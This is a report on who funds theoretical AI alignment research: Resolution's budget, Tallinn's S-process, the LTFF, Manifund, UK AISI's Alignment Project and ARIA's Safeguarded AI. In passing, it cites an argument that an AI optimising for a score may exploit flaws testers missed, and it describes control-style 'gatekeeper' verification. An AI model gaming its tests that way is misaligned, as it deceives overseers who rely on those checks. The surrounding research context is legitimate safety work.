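The table assumes an average of 60 staff and no other income, and it treats the small regranting budget as Resolution's own spending. Funding per person-year depends as much on staff numbers as on the term. Over two years, the base comes to $1.35 million per person-year with 40 staff and about $0.68 million with 80.

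Resolution was approaching 30 people in early August, according to a recruiting notice for it in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*. It planned to grow to more than 60 within six months, according to a July listing on the effective altruism *Opportunities Board* with a description written by AI. If Resolution grew steadily from 30 to 60 in six months and then stopped growing, the base would cover 112.5 person-years over two years, at $0.96 million each. Starting below 60 therefore makes little difference unless hiring is much slower than planned.

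Staff costs would take up about half of the two-year figure. A research scientist on Resolution's second pay grade earns $346,000 a year, and might cost about $450,000 if benefits, payroll taxes and office space add 30 per cent. With $0.9 million per person per year, that leaves another $450,000 for AI tokens, chips and everything else, or $27 million a year across 60 people. If the base grant has to last three years, this remainder falls by two thirds, to about $150,000 per person or $9 million a year, unless Resolution receives the conditional $52 million or hires fewer people.

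This is an expensive way to employ theorists. CORAL spent roughly $200,000 per researcher in a year. At that rate, the base would pay for 540 researcher-years instead of 120. Part of the difference comes from Berkeley salaries, and part from the computing that the founders consider essential to their plan.

The conditions on the $52 million concern hiring and computing needs, so Resolution could meet them without proving anything. They keep Coefficient Giving from paying for staff and chips that Resolution turns out not to need. A condition tied to results would be hard to write for research that may take years to succeed, and it could discourage the negative findings that Resolution wants to publish.

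### Why one large organisation?

The founders' main argument is that researchers will make faster progress in the same building. If separate groups share ideas every six months and superintelligence arrives in two or three years, they will get only four to six exchanges, whereas people in the same building can talk every day. Resolution also thinks its programmes will often fill gaps in each other's work. For example, singular learning theory may show when in training to intervene, but not which behaviour to aim for. Scalable oversight may help with that choice, but it depends on knowing what shortcuts a model is likely to learn.

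A large organisation can also spread some fixed costs over more work. AI companies may not lend their most advanced models to outsiders with weak security, and a small nonprofit would find it expensive to pay for good security or for engineers to build tools for automated research. The founders also say that one large organisation can raise money more easily than several small ones. They first aimed to raise $100 million to $150 million, with perhaps ten times as much to follow, so the full grant exceeds their initial goal.

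The argument from security and engineering is stronger than the argument from shared ideas. The founders' main example of useful exchange is the collaboration between AISI's alignment team and Timaeus when they were still separate organisations. That collaboration was evidently productive enough to make them want to merge, but it also shows that theorists can work together without a common employer.

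Asked whether Resolution might one day put everything into its best programme, Irving replied that the others should keep a share because extra spending on computing for any one programme has diminishing returns. By the same reasoning, a funder could spread its money across more organisations.

### Independence from the labs

The founders considered joining an AI company, which would have given them access to the best models, ready-made security and a view of how companies train their systems. They stayed outside partly because they may find that alignment is very hard, and they expect to be freer to publicise this as outsiders. They wrote in the launch announcement that they might need to "yell". Irving has since said that he would rather publish obstacles continually than save them for a final warning. He points out that complexity theorists already celebrate such results. Three of the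 best-known results in their field show that whole families of methods cannot settle whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

The founders also think that safety research inside the labs has narrowed to a few mostly experimental approaches, and that urgent work tends to draw people away from trying anything else. Irving told 80,000 Hours that the labs used to dismiss theory and now say they want to do it, but still do hardly any. He attributes this to decades of experience with experiments working well.

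Irving's interviewer, Tom Reed, suggested that some of the planned work, such as experiments on personas, might be easier in a lab with large training runs. Irving answered that several of the important papers had used small, openly available models. That is a fair answer for early experiments, but someone eventually has to test the methods on the most advanced systems, and Resolution needs the companies' help to do that. It also depends on them for AI tools. Its plans for automation mention OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, so some of the money that Coefficient Giving gave to support an independent approach will pay the labs for tokens.

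### Who loses staff and opportunities?

Few people have enough experience to help found a new alignment group, and Resolution acknowledges that it may worsen the shortage by recruiting them. By August it had merged with Timaeus. The merger probably supplied most of the nearly 30 people Resolution then employed, since Timaeus had about 20 staff in the spring. That early growth brought existing theorists into one organization more than it added new ones. Resolution has also taken on Gillen's agent foundations team.

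AISI lost several members of its alignment team and its chief scientist, Irving. He left for family reasons and still thinks many safety researchers at AI companies should move to governments or nonprofits. But he says AISI finds it much easier to hire talented junior people than senior ones, so the people who left were probably hard to replace.

Resolution does not currently plan to hire people who still need substantial mentoring, and its founders worry that this could reduce opportunities for younger researchers. If senior researchers leave groups that used to train newcomers, the field may produce fewer new ideas later. The founders would like something like postdoctoral posts for young people with their own research agendas, but have not offered to create them.

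Resolution has proposed some remedies for the harm to smaller groups. It intends to publish its work quickly and openly unless a review finds that the work could be misused. It would also like to share its automation tools, though the security measures that give it access to advanced models may prevent this. At the launch, the founders said they might explore regranting and would meanwhile urge funders to support smaller organisations. The regranting budget followed a few weeks later, and Resolution plans to spend part of it on infrastructure that the whole community uses. Resolution has not said how large the budget is, so the budget's value to other groups is hard to estimate.

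### A semester for mathematicians

Coefficient Giving has also funded an attempt to bring new people into the field. In September 2026 Jacob Tsimerman, who had won the Fields Medal in July, founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute with Andrew Critch of the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley. Twelve days after the first conversation, Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million. Tsimerman, who had at first announced that he would join OpenAI, took leave from the University of Toronto.

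The institute plans to bring up to 30 mathematics faculty members to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester to learn from advanced AI developers and work with them on ways to measure AI's risks (Hemmadi, 2026, *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*). Computer scientists and physicists can also take part, according to Jackson in the German newspaper interview *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit* ("I fear for our safety"). The first semester begins in January 2027. The institute aims to have 10 to 30 people that month and 30 to 100 in September, according to a notice in Astral Codex Ten.

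The initial grant probably covers the first semester comfortably. If each visitor cost $300,000 a year, about what Resolution's lowest-paid research scientists cost with overheads, 30 visitors would cost $4.5 million for half a year. A hundred would cost $15 million, more than the whole grant. The institute is already looking for other donors.

Mathematicians may be unusually willing to move into theoretical AI safety research. *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, an essay from September 2026, describes academics distressed to see amateurs use AI to prove important theorems, and senior researchers leaving for frontier labs. The author's colleagues, who had reacted to talk of AI risk with disbelief a year earlier, were now asking what they should do. Tsimerman had worked on the geometry problem that OpenAI's model solved in May.

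A semester is a short time to learn a new subject and contribute to it. It could be enough if Irving is right that the missing definitions are shallow. It could also serve as a long job interview, much as ARC's visits do. The institute is less likely than Resolution to take staff from alignment groups, because it draws on established academics whom those groups do not already employ.

### Money for new founders

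Project Tailwind, which Coefficient Giving also launched in September, invites people to start AI safety organisations. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* calls top talent the bottleneck to progress and describes a search that includes talent scouts and a bounty for referring successful founders. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists three sizes of funding.

| Stage | Amount | Intended use | Length |
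|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-seed | $200,000–2 million | Develop an idea and build a team | 9–18 months |
| Seed | $2 million–20 million | Launch and expand an organisation | 18–36 months |
| Scale | $20 million–200 million or more | Back an exceptional founding team, or expand a proven group | Not stated |

Founders can apply for the next stage as soon as their work is going well, without waiting for the first grant to run out. That would help theory groups avoid the funding gaps that Simplex and Timaeus had to plan around. Budgets can include competitive salaries, and people who don't yet have a legal entity can apply for the first stage. Promising applicants submit a proposal, and the strongest may go straight to a short pitch meeting. Coefficient Giving aims to decide quickly after that.

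Theorists may apply, since the programme accepts ideas outside its own list. It also accepts proposals for new teams at existing organisations, which would suit a mathematician who wants to do research without running a nonprofit. However, it mostly looks for skills in engineering, machine learning and auditing, and experience of starting companies, and it asks founders to take "a direct shot" at catastrophic risks. A group that studies idealised agents would have to explain in a short pitch meeting how its theorems could directly reduce those risks.

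The smallest grant is four times the $50,000 minimum in the 2025 call. A theorist who needs money only for a year's living costs, or for a few months to test an idea, would have to ask for far more than they need or look for another donor.

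## What have Jaan Tallinn, the Long-Term Future Fund and smaller donors paid for?

Jaan Tallinn has often been the other donor to small theory groups. Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who studied theoretical physics, made his first fortune from Skype. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* reports that he doubted AI was a threat until 2009, when he talked for four hours with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI. He then invested in AI companies, including DeepMind and Anthropic, hoping to steer them towards safety. In 2023 he told Semafor that this plan had failed, but the investments made him much richer. His stake in Anthropic was worth $15.6 billion at the offer price when the company went public in November 2026, according to CzechCrunch's *Dlouhé roky upozorňuje, že AI zničí lidstvo* ("For years he has warned that AI will destroy humanity"), though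 he cannot sell the shares yet.

Tallinn's stated priorities lean towards restraining AI. They include data centre certification, speed limits on development, liability laws, committees with a veto, and off-switches. He also wants to support constructive work, such as safety specifications for AI and controls built into hardware. Of these priorities, only the work on specifications has an obvious role for theory.

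In 2020 Tallinn made a five-year pledge that tied his giving to the price of the cryptocurrency ether. *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 philanthropy overview* (Tallinn, 2025) puts his 2024 grants at $51 million, compared with the $42 million the pledge required, which was 20,000 times ether's lowest price that year. The pledge has now ended, but he promised at least $10 million for the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF) 2025 round, which recommended more than three times that amount.

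### How the S-process works

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) divides Tallinn's money among applicants using the S-process, where S stands for "simulation". Tallinn developed it with Andrew Critch and Oliver Habryka, according to *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations*.

Tallinn first chooses a panel of evaluators, whom SFF calls recommenders. Each evaluator reads applications and draws a curve for each applicant, showing how much good another dollar would do given how much the applicant has already received. Three numbers define the curve: the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how sharply the curve bends between those points. The evaluators then debate their assessments in a series of meetings and revise their curves. Tallinn draws similar curves for the evaluators, showing how much he values letting each of them direct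 another dollar.

A program then simulates giving the money away, typically $1,000 at a time. It assigns each $1,000 to the evaluator who ranks highest on Tallinn's curves at that point, then passes it to the applicant that evaluator currently values most. Because the applicant now has more money, every evaluator's curve gives a lower value for that applicant's next dollar. The program repeats this until it has allocated the whole budget.

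Suppose two evaluators, Ana and Ben, take equal turns and direct $80,000 each. There are three applicants, and each curve is a straight line that reaches zero at $100,000. If an evaluator values an applicant's first dollar at *v*, the next dollar after the applicant has received *x* dollars is worth *v*(1 − *x*/100,000).

| Applicant | Ana's value for the first dollar | Ben's value for the first dollar | Resulting grant |
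|---|---|---|---|
| Theory group | 10 | 0 | $80,000 |
| Policy group | 4 | 8 | $60,000 |
| Training programme | 0 | 4 | $20,000 |

Ana gives everything to the theory group. Even after $80,000, another dollar there is worth 2 to her, compared with 1.6 at the policy group, which by then has $60,000 from Ben. Ben gives only to the policy group until it has $50,000. Another dollar there is then worth 4 to him, the same as the first dollar to the training programme, so he divides the rest between the two. He stops when another dollar to either is worth 3.2.

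The theory group gets the largest grant even though Ben thinks its work is worthless. If both evaluators had to approve every grant, the group would get nothing. If one person whose opinions were the average of theirs allocated all $160,000, it would get about $68,000. SFF designed the process to favour applicants whom at least one evaluator is excited about, which suits a field where good judges disagree as much as Open Philanthropy's reviewers did about MIRI.

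The theory group's grant also depends entirely on Ana. If Tallinn set his curves so that she directed only $20,000 and Ben $140,000, it would fall to $20,000, while the policy group would get $80,000 and the training programme $60,000. In one 2021 round, the most trusted evaluator directed about twice as much as the least trusted.

Tallinn can adjust the final amounts, decline a recommendation, or make grants that were not recommended. Since 2024, SFF has included a simulated evaluator whose curves are the average of everyone's, which gives some money to applicants with broad but mild support.

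The curves can put small groups at a disadvantage. In 2021 the software assumed by default that the value of each additional dollar falls in a straight line. If an evaluator thought a group could use up to $1 million, the dollar after its first $500,000 still counted for half as much as the first. A group that needed exactly $100,000, and would use all of it well, had difficulty getting the full sum because its curve fell to zero at $100,000. Evaluators could bend the curve to compensate, but only partly. Theorists with modest budgets therefore had a reason to ask for more than they needed.

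### Speculation grants

A round takes six to eight months, so SFF also lets about 40 people, called speculators, approve grants from Tallinn's money in as little as a week. According to *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program*, their combined budget was about $20 million in early 2025, up from $4 million when the program began. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *Win a Scott Aaronson Speculation Grant!* (2022) that he had $200,000 to direct to charities as he saw fit when he joined.

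SFF subtracts a speculation grant from whatever it recommends for the same group in the next round, so the group ends up with the larger of the two amounts. For example, the theorist James Payor received a speculation grant of $210,000 in 2025. SFF later recommended $202,000 in the round, so he kept the $210,000 and got nothing more.

The round also determines how much a speculator can give away next. In SFF's example, a speculator with a budget of $200,000 approves a $50,000 grant, leaving $150,000. The evaluators later judge that the grant did as much good as $33,000 spent on the best use in the round. Tallinn has decided to pay back three times this value, so the speculator's budget rises by $99,000, to $249,000. This rewards speculators for anticipating the evaluators' opinions. They may still support work that the evaluators are likely to dislike, but their budgets will shrink.

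More than 95 per cent of the applications that reached past rounds had first received a speculation grant, so speculators largely decide which applications are considered. The 18 speculators who have made their names public include theorists such as Yudkowsky and four of the five people who wrote MIRI's paper on logical induction. A theorist whose work looks obscure to most donors can get into a round if one of these people understands it.

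### What theory received from Tallinn's rounds

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists $19.01 million in recommended grants, and its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $34.33 million. The table separates groups that mainly do theory from groups that combine it with other research or with training. It leaves out MIRI, which had turned away from research by then. A dash means the published list contains no grant to that group.

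| Recipient | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Eisenstat Research Program | $103,000 | $593,000 |
| Timaeus | $343,000 | $276,000 |
| John Wentworth | – | $258,000 |
| Agent Foundations Field Network (two projects) | – | $244,000 |
| David Lorell | – | $230,000 |
| James Payor | – | $202,000 |
| Alignment Research Center | $197,000 | – |
| CORAL | – | $140,000 |
| Simplex | $74,000 | – |
| **Mainly theory** | **$717,000 (3.8%)** | **$1,943,000 (5.7%)** |
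| PIBBSS | – | $1,014,000 |
| Alignment of Complex Systems group | $64,000 | $706,000 |
| Topos Institute | $213,000 | $220,000 |
| Live Theory | – | $128,000 |
| ALTER | – | $82,000 |
| **Including mixed groups** | **$994,000 (5.2%)** | **$4,093,000 (11.9%)** |

About $29 million of the 2025 round went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). The mainly theoretical groups received $1.9 million, around 7 per cent of that, which would pay for about ten people for a year at CORAL's cost per researcher. CORAL's grant would cover one researcher for eight months.

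The tables do not cover all of SFF's grants. SFF organised about $41 million of gifts in 2024, according to a copy of its homepage on Longterm Wiki, so that year's table includes less than half of the money. The rest may include more theory grants.

SFF had also introduced matching pledges, so Tallinn would pay part of the 2025 money only if a group raised money from others. Each group chose its own matching rate, and the software favoured groups that accepted a pledge because it counted the outside money as a benefit. Timaeus's $276,000 included a $206,000 pledge at 75 cents per outside dollar, so Timaeus had to raise about $275,000 to claim the full pledge. Its unconditional money fell from $343,000 in 2024 to $70,000 in 2025.

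PIBBSS, a nonprofit that helps researchers from other sciences move into AI safety, had to match $994,000 of its $1,014,000 with money from other donors. Matching pledges like this can attract new donors to a group, but they are least useful to theorists with no other donors, who most need Tallinn's money.

SFF changes its evaluators from round to round, so one panel may fund a group that the previous one rejected. These changes also make grantees' income hard to predict. The Eisenstat programme's grant rose almost sixfold in a year, while ARC and Simplex appear only in the 2024 list.

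A few people can decide most of a grant. In 2025 SFF had a main panel of six evaluators and two panels of three, one focused on freedom and the other on fairness. All three panels could fund any eligible applicant. The freedom panel supplied $1,002,000 of SFF's funding for PIBBSS and $689,000 of its grant to the Alignment of Complex Systems group.

The freedom panel also supplied $1,561,000 of the $1,607,000 recommended for MIRI. MIRI's leaders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, sat on the main panel in 2025. SFF's 2021 rules barred evaluators from funding a group if they had a conflict of interest, but let other evaluators fund it. If the same rule applied in 2025, Bourgon and Soares could not have supported MIRI, and the freedom panel made up for the support they could not give.

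The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who has evaluated applications for SFF three times, was one of the three people on the freedom panel. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Mowshowitz (2025) still valued agent foundations and other technical research outside the dominant approach, although he thought influencing the AI policies of companies and governments did more good. He had struggled to find worthy applications in 2021. By 2024 they were abundant, and in 2025 many strong applicants were coming to need more than SFF could give them.

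Mowshowitz said he worked far more than the required hours but still could not seriously investigate every promising application, so he relied heavily on rules of thumb. This probably hurts theory groups more than most applicants, because newcomers need a long time to understand their research. Tallinn's process gives a theory group more chances to find a sympathetic reader, but that reader may have only a few hours to assess its work.

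Mowshowitz also argued that applying for grants damages the research, because people who must regularly justify their work avoid ambitious projects and choose ones that outsiders can easily understand. He recommended that donors give unconditional grants to individuals whose judgement they trust. All the theory grants in SFF's 2024 and 2025 tables are for general support, which avoids part of the problem, but recipients still have to reapply.

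The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) planned to distribute $20 million to $40 million in 2026 and expected to announce the main results in September. It set aside $6 million to $12 million of this for new rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, leaving $14 million to $28 million for the main round, where theorists compete. Even $28 million would be less than the 2025 total. However, SFF often exceeds its estimates. It gave more in 2025 than the $10 million to $20 million it had expected, and its round in the first half of 2023 distributed $21 million rather than the estimated $10 million, according to its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*.

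### Lightcone Commons

In 2026 Habryka announced Lightcone Commons, a fund that uses the S-process but is meant to take applicants and evaluators less time. It aims to run four rounds a year, which would shorten waits like Simplex's. The first round, of about $20 million, closed to applications on 23 August, with recommendations scheduled for 23 October. Four rounds of that size would distribute about $80 million a year, more than twice SFF's 2025 round.

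The fund's initial money comes from Tallinn, Moskovitz, the LTFF and others. Moskovitz's contribution is notable because Good Ventures had stopped funding Habryka's organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong. A shared fund with outside evaluators lets Moskovitz support unusual work without assessing each group himself, though the evaluators may prefer policy or experiments to theory.

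### The Long-Term Future Fund

SFF cannot recommend money for individuals unless a charity agrees to receive it on their behalf. The LTFF fills this gap by making grants to individuals, independent researchers and new projects. It began in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism. Its grants usually range from $5,000 to $200,000.

The LTFF has historically given about $6 million a year in 100 to 200 grants, or $30,000 to $60,000 each on average. An average grant could support a theorist for five to ten months at the rate Iliad pays its fellows. The largest would pay for a CORAL researcher for about a year, including overheads. Such grants suit someone who wants to test an idea or complete a first paper, but cannot sustain a research group.

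The LTFF's grant managers all work part-time, and their hours add up to roughly one full-time job. Even if they spent all of that time on successful applications, they would have one or two working days for each, and they also have to read the unsuccessful ones. The LTFF therefore cannot study a difficult mathematical proposal as closely as Open Philanthropy studied MIRI's work in 2016, and must depend more on the applicant's record and on what its managers already know.

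The LTFF has not published a list of its grants since early 2024, so outsiders cannot tell how much of its recent money went to theory. In April 2026 it announced that it was hiring new leadership and warned that decisions might be slow during the transition. A delay of a few months matters more to someone living on a single small grant than to an organisation with several donors.

Tallinn has also supported other funds of this kind. In its 2024 round, SFF recommended $530,000 for the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which had spun off from the LTFF the year before.

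### Regranting through Manifund

Manifund, which Austin Chen founded in 2023, publishes every application and gives each regrantor it chooses a budget for grants. It can complete a grant within days. One regrantor, Ryan Kidd, helps lead MATS, a training programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors. He gave PIBBSS $25,000 and explained his reasons in *Why I funded PIBBSS* (Kidd, 2024).

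Kidd expected much of the basic research that PIBBSS supports to fail. But he thought it could be critical if the main approaches to alignment didn't work, if AI improved itself faster than he expected, or if researchers turned out to have more time. The large funders had moved towards applied work, which left this research neglected. PIBBSS had also helped experienced scientists from other fields start new lines of research, including Shai of Simplex.

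Kidd thought his own programme was poorly suited to that task. MATS lasts ten weeks, with an optional four-month extension, and selects people to work on their mentors' ideas. He thought someone who connects a new theory to experiments needs 12 to 24 months to develop. Few organisations advertise jobs for such people, but the people who succeed often start their own research groups.

Manifund's donors had left the choice to Kidd, who admitted that he didn't know how to evaluate this kind of research and preferred to leave that to PIBBSS. That is reasonable if PIBBSS chooses well, but Kidd had not examined its selection process. He encouraged PIBBSS to publish the details and invite criticism.

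He gave the minimum amount that PIBBSS had requested, to leave other donors time to consider it. PIBBSS already had a large budget, so he thought his money would make more difference at smaller, more speculative projects. He also worried that PIBBSS might abandon unusual ideas for mainstream research on the inner workings of trained models.

Nora Ammann, a co-founder of PIBBSS who had recently stepped down as its leader, replied that she had not been entirely happy with its concrete research results in the first two years. She had seen many intriguing theories lead nowhere because nothing forced their authors to make testable predictions. She still wanted PIBBSS to put theory first, but she wanted about 10 to 15 per cent of its fellows to do experimental machine learning.

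Lucas Teixeira, its research director, also favoured rapid feedback from today's AI systems. Adam Scholl objected that Darwin, Carnot and Shannon had hardly depended on rapid feedback. Teixeira replied that Carnot and Shannon had probably benefited from the engineering of their time.

Scholl's examples show that important theories can develop without quick experiments, but they don't show how a donor could have recognised those theories early. Ammann's test is more useful for deciding on grants, because a donor who can't follow the mathematics can still check whether a theory makes predictions about a real system, as Simplex's did.

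### Gifts to MIRI, and what Open Philanthropy left to others

MIRI has had private donors whom most theory groups lack. They probably supplied much of its money during the years when it did not fundraise, since Open Philanthropy made its last grant to MIRI in 2020. Moskovitz's gift in 2026 was larger than any single grant Open Philanthropy had made to MIRI. To receive the $1,392,000 that Tallinn pledged in 2025, MIRI had to raise the same amount from other donors by the end of that year. By then, little of the money from private donors was for theory.

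Tallinn differs most clearly from Open Philanthropy on agent foundations. In the year that Open Philanthropy advised most applicants to avoid the subject, his round included about $1.5 million in recommended grants for the Eisenstat programme, Wentworth, Lorell, Payor and the Agent Foundations Field Network. That is roughly 40 per cent of what Open Philanthropy had given MIRI each year under its 2020 grant. Tallinn kept several researchers working on the subject, but he did not replace the support the field had lost.

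Tallinn and Open Philanthropy also both funded ARC and MIRI. Tallinn's 2024 grant to ARC was less than a third of the yearly amount Open Philanthropy awarded it in 2022, so his grant was a useful supplement to Open Philanthropy's funding but not a substitute for it.

Tallinn alone financed SFF's main rounds in 2024 and 2025, and theorists could get that money without Open Philanthropy's approval. The matching pledges weakened this independence somewhat, because a group that Open Philanthropy had rejected still had to persuade another donor to give before it could claim the full amount.

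## What do governments, companies and science foundations pay for?

Governments, companies and science foundations mostly fund theory through universities. Few of the groups that Tallinn and Open Philanthropy supported are based at universities. The two largest sources are British public programmes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) runs the Alignment Project, and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which backs ambitious and risky research, runs Safeguarded AI. Only part of each programme's money has gone to theory.

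### The Alignment Project

UK AISI launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with just over £15 million (about $20 million). Its backers included Canada's AI safety institute, the foundation Schmidt Sciences, ARIA, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compared the sum with the roughly $12 million that Open Philanthropy, Transformer's main funder, gave to technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024.

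The fund had grown to £27 million by February 2026, when UK AISI announced the first grants. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of the increase, and Microsoft and the Australian government's AI safety institute also joined. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one in 13 applications. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and £27 million across 60 projects is an average of £450,000.

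Applicants first sent a short expression of interest. Each shortlisted team then worked for about four weeks with a researcher from AISI, called a research sponsor, who helped improve the plan and the budget. A separate panel judged the revised proposal. UK AISI's *How to apply* lists five criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical usefulness and the team's ability to deliver.

A proposal had to pass all five. In Tallinn's S-process, one enthusiastic evaluator can get a large grant for work the others think is worthless. The Alignment Project's rules make that much harder, which protects public money but probably also excludes some of the stranger ideas in agent foundations.

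The rules are easier for academics who are new to alignment. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* sorts open problems by discipline, so an economist or a complexity theorist can go straight to the questions in their field. The areas run roughly from most theoretical to most empirical, and UK AISI told applicants that it had no preference for either kind of work.

### How much of it is theory?

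Six of the funded projects give an idea of the mix.

| Project leaders | Subject | Main product |
|---|---|---|
| Dirk Bergemann (Yale), Stephen Morris (MIT) and colleagues | Rules and incentives for controlling AI | Theory |
| Benjamin Van Roy (Stanford) | How training can produce a dangerously misaligned system | Theory |
| Alex Smolin (Toulouse), Piotr Dworczak (Northwestern) | Trust and misalignment between people and AI | Theory |
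| John Duchi (Stanford) and colleagues | What data an AI needs to reflect people's honest preferences | Probably mixed |
| Eva Silverstein, Surya Ganguli (Stanford) | A more predictable training algorithm | Experiments based on theory |
| LawZero | An AI that proposes hypotheses and checks them | A working system |

Bergemann and Morris are economists who study how rules and information affect people's behaviour. Part of their project is about memory. A developer can build an AI system that forgets a conversation, which a company can't make an employee do, so the theory of incentives can include options for AI that aren't available for people.

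Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes Van Roy's project as a general mathematical model of how training can produce an AI that poses catastrophic risk. TSE's *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026) notes that Smolin and Dworczak also come from economics.

Silverstein and Ganguli's project is harder to classify. Today's training algorithms produce strong models, but nobody can predict which of many possible solutions the algorithms will reach. Silverstein helped develop an algorithm whose results should follow a known probability distribution. The researchers will test it at a larger scale and see whether it can steer training towards a complicated, aligned solution when a simpler, misaligned one is available.

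Three of the six are clearly theory, but the six are not a random sample, because UK AISI chose three to show the range of its grants and the winners' universities publicised the other three. A reasonable guess is that theory accounts for between a quarter and a half of the 60 projects. That would be 15 to 30 projects, worth roughly £7 million to £14 million ($9 million to $18 million) at the average grant size, with some of the money spread over two years. Even the lower figure exceeds the $4.1 million recommended for theory and mixed groups combined in Tallinn's 2025 round.

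The project's advisers also favour theory more than Open Philanthropy's advisers did in 2016. Two of them, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and the computer scientist Andrea Lincoln, have publicly endorsed the search for provable guarantees. Lincoln argues that a solution has to withstand "optimization pressure". An AI that searches hard for ways to score well may find a flaw no tester thought of, whereas a proof can cover every case its assumptions allow.

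Another adviser, Yoshua Bengio, founded LawZero, which won one of the grants. UK AISI asks reviewers to consider conflicts of interest from the first stage, but the overlap shows how few senior people the field has.

### The missing second round

In February 2026, Britain's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology said in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* that a second round would open that summer. The round did not open, and by August UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* stated that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though AISI expected to offer other academic grants.

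UK AISI did not give a reason there, but the departures to Resolution probably contributed. AISI's alignment team ran the project, and several of its members left around June, just before the second round was due to open. A new round would have needed research sponsors to help applicants and supervise the winners. The first 60 projects also still need supervision, which typically includes a monthly call. Irving has stayed on as an adviser.

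Money may be another reason. The first round used the whole £27 million, so a second would have required new contributions from the coalition.

Theorists would find AISI's other grants a poor substitute. The Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025, offers £50,000 to £200,000 for research on security problems such as cyberattacks and the misuse of AI, according to UK AISI's *Grants*. The fund also accepts other innovative topics, but a theorist would have to show a clear path to practical impact.

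### Safeguarded AI

ARIA's programme began with a plan to use mathematics to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would keep other AI systems within agreed limits when they did a particular job, such as balancing an electricity grid. The plan came from the programme's first director, the software engineer David Dalrymple. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) announced £59 million for this over four years.

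*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, sets out the three parts of the method. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier supplies a checkable proof that the AI will meet the specification if the world model is correct.

A simplified example shows how this works. Suppose an AI must keep a grid's frequency within 0.5 hertz of its target. In the world model, the AI removes a tenth of any deviation every second, and a random disturbance then adds up to 0.02 hertz in either direction. If the deviation is at most 0.2 hertz now, one second later it will be at most

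0.9 × 0.2 + 0.02 = 0.2 hertz.

The same calculation applies to every later second, so a deviation that starts at or below 0.2 hertz never exceeds it. Finding the right bound can be very hard in a realistic system, but the AI can do it. Checking the bound is easy, so a small program that people understand can do it, and nobody has to trust the AI that found the proof.

People do have to trust the world model. If real disturbances reach 0.06 hertz, the deviation can climb towards 0.6 hertz, and the grid can fail even though the proof contains no mistake. Engineers can measure disturbances on a grid, but modelling how millions of people respond to an AI's advice would be far harder. One belief behind the programme, listed in ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI*, is that people will eventually be able to model even the social conditions for human flourishing. The method depends heavily on that belief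 being right for any AI that acts freely in the world, but much less for one that runs a grid.

### What ARIA paid theorists to do

The first funding call of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme offered £3.5 million, about 6 per cent of the programme's budget. The programme lists 22 theory projects. If they shared exactly £3.5 million, they received an average of about £160,000 each.

Most of them work on a common mathematical language for world models and specifications. Engineers describe a turbine with differential equations and its control software with code, so a proof about the two together needs a language that covers both. The language also has to handle uncertainty, both where people can assign probabilities and where they can't. Many of the researchers use category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how structures fit together.

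People at universities lead 16 of the 22 projects. The other leaders, including Kosoy, work independently or at small organisations. Her learning-theoretic project and a computational mechanics project led by Fernando Rosas at the University of Sussex are closest to what private donors call alignment theory. Most of the rest would fit in a computer science department where nobody was interested in alignment.

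ARIA also funds 15 smaller projects outside the main programme, for up to £500,000 each. Several are on alignment theory. Murfet received a grant for singular learning theory while at Timaeus, and Kosoy received one for CORAL. A third project is on how to get a model to reveal what it knows, the problem ARC illustrated with the bank's security camera. A full £500,000 grant would cover CORAL's costs for about 20 months, so these grants can matter more to a small theory group than the much larger sums in the main programme.

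A further £14.2 million went to a call for teams to turn the theory into software and design ways for people to use it, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. That is about four times as much as the first theory call.

### ARIA's change of direction

The biggest award was going to be £18 million for one nonprofit to develop the machine learning that the gatekeeper needed. ARIA paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals. In late 2025, shortly before the deadline, Dalrymple told a colleague that he would probably choose none of them, because AI companies' models had improved faster than he expected and he thought they would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway.

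ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping the competition at once. Dalrymple recalls in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he had not realised he could, but he quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive. Very few public funders could cancel an £18 million award so easily. Cancelling it saved money that would probably have had little effect, but the teams that had prepared proposals lost months of work.

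ARIA moved the £18 million into the mathematical tools, and some of it may have paid for more theory. ARIA also dropped a planned second funding call for uses in physical systems, such as grids, and turned to cybersecurity instead. It is now spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure.

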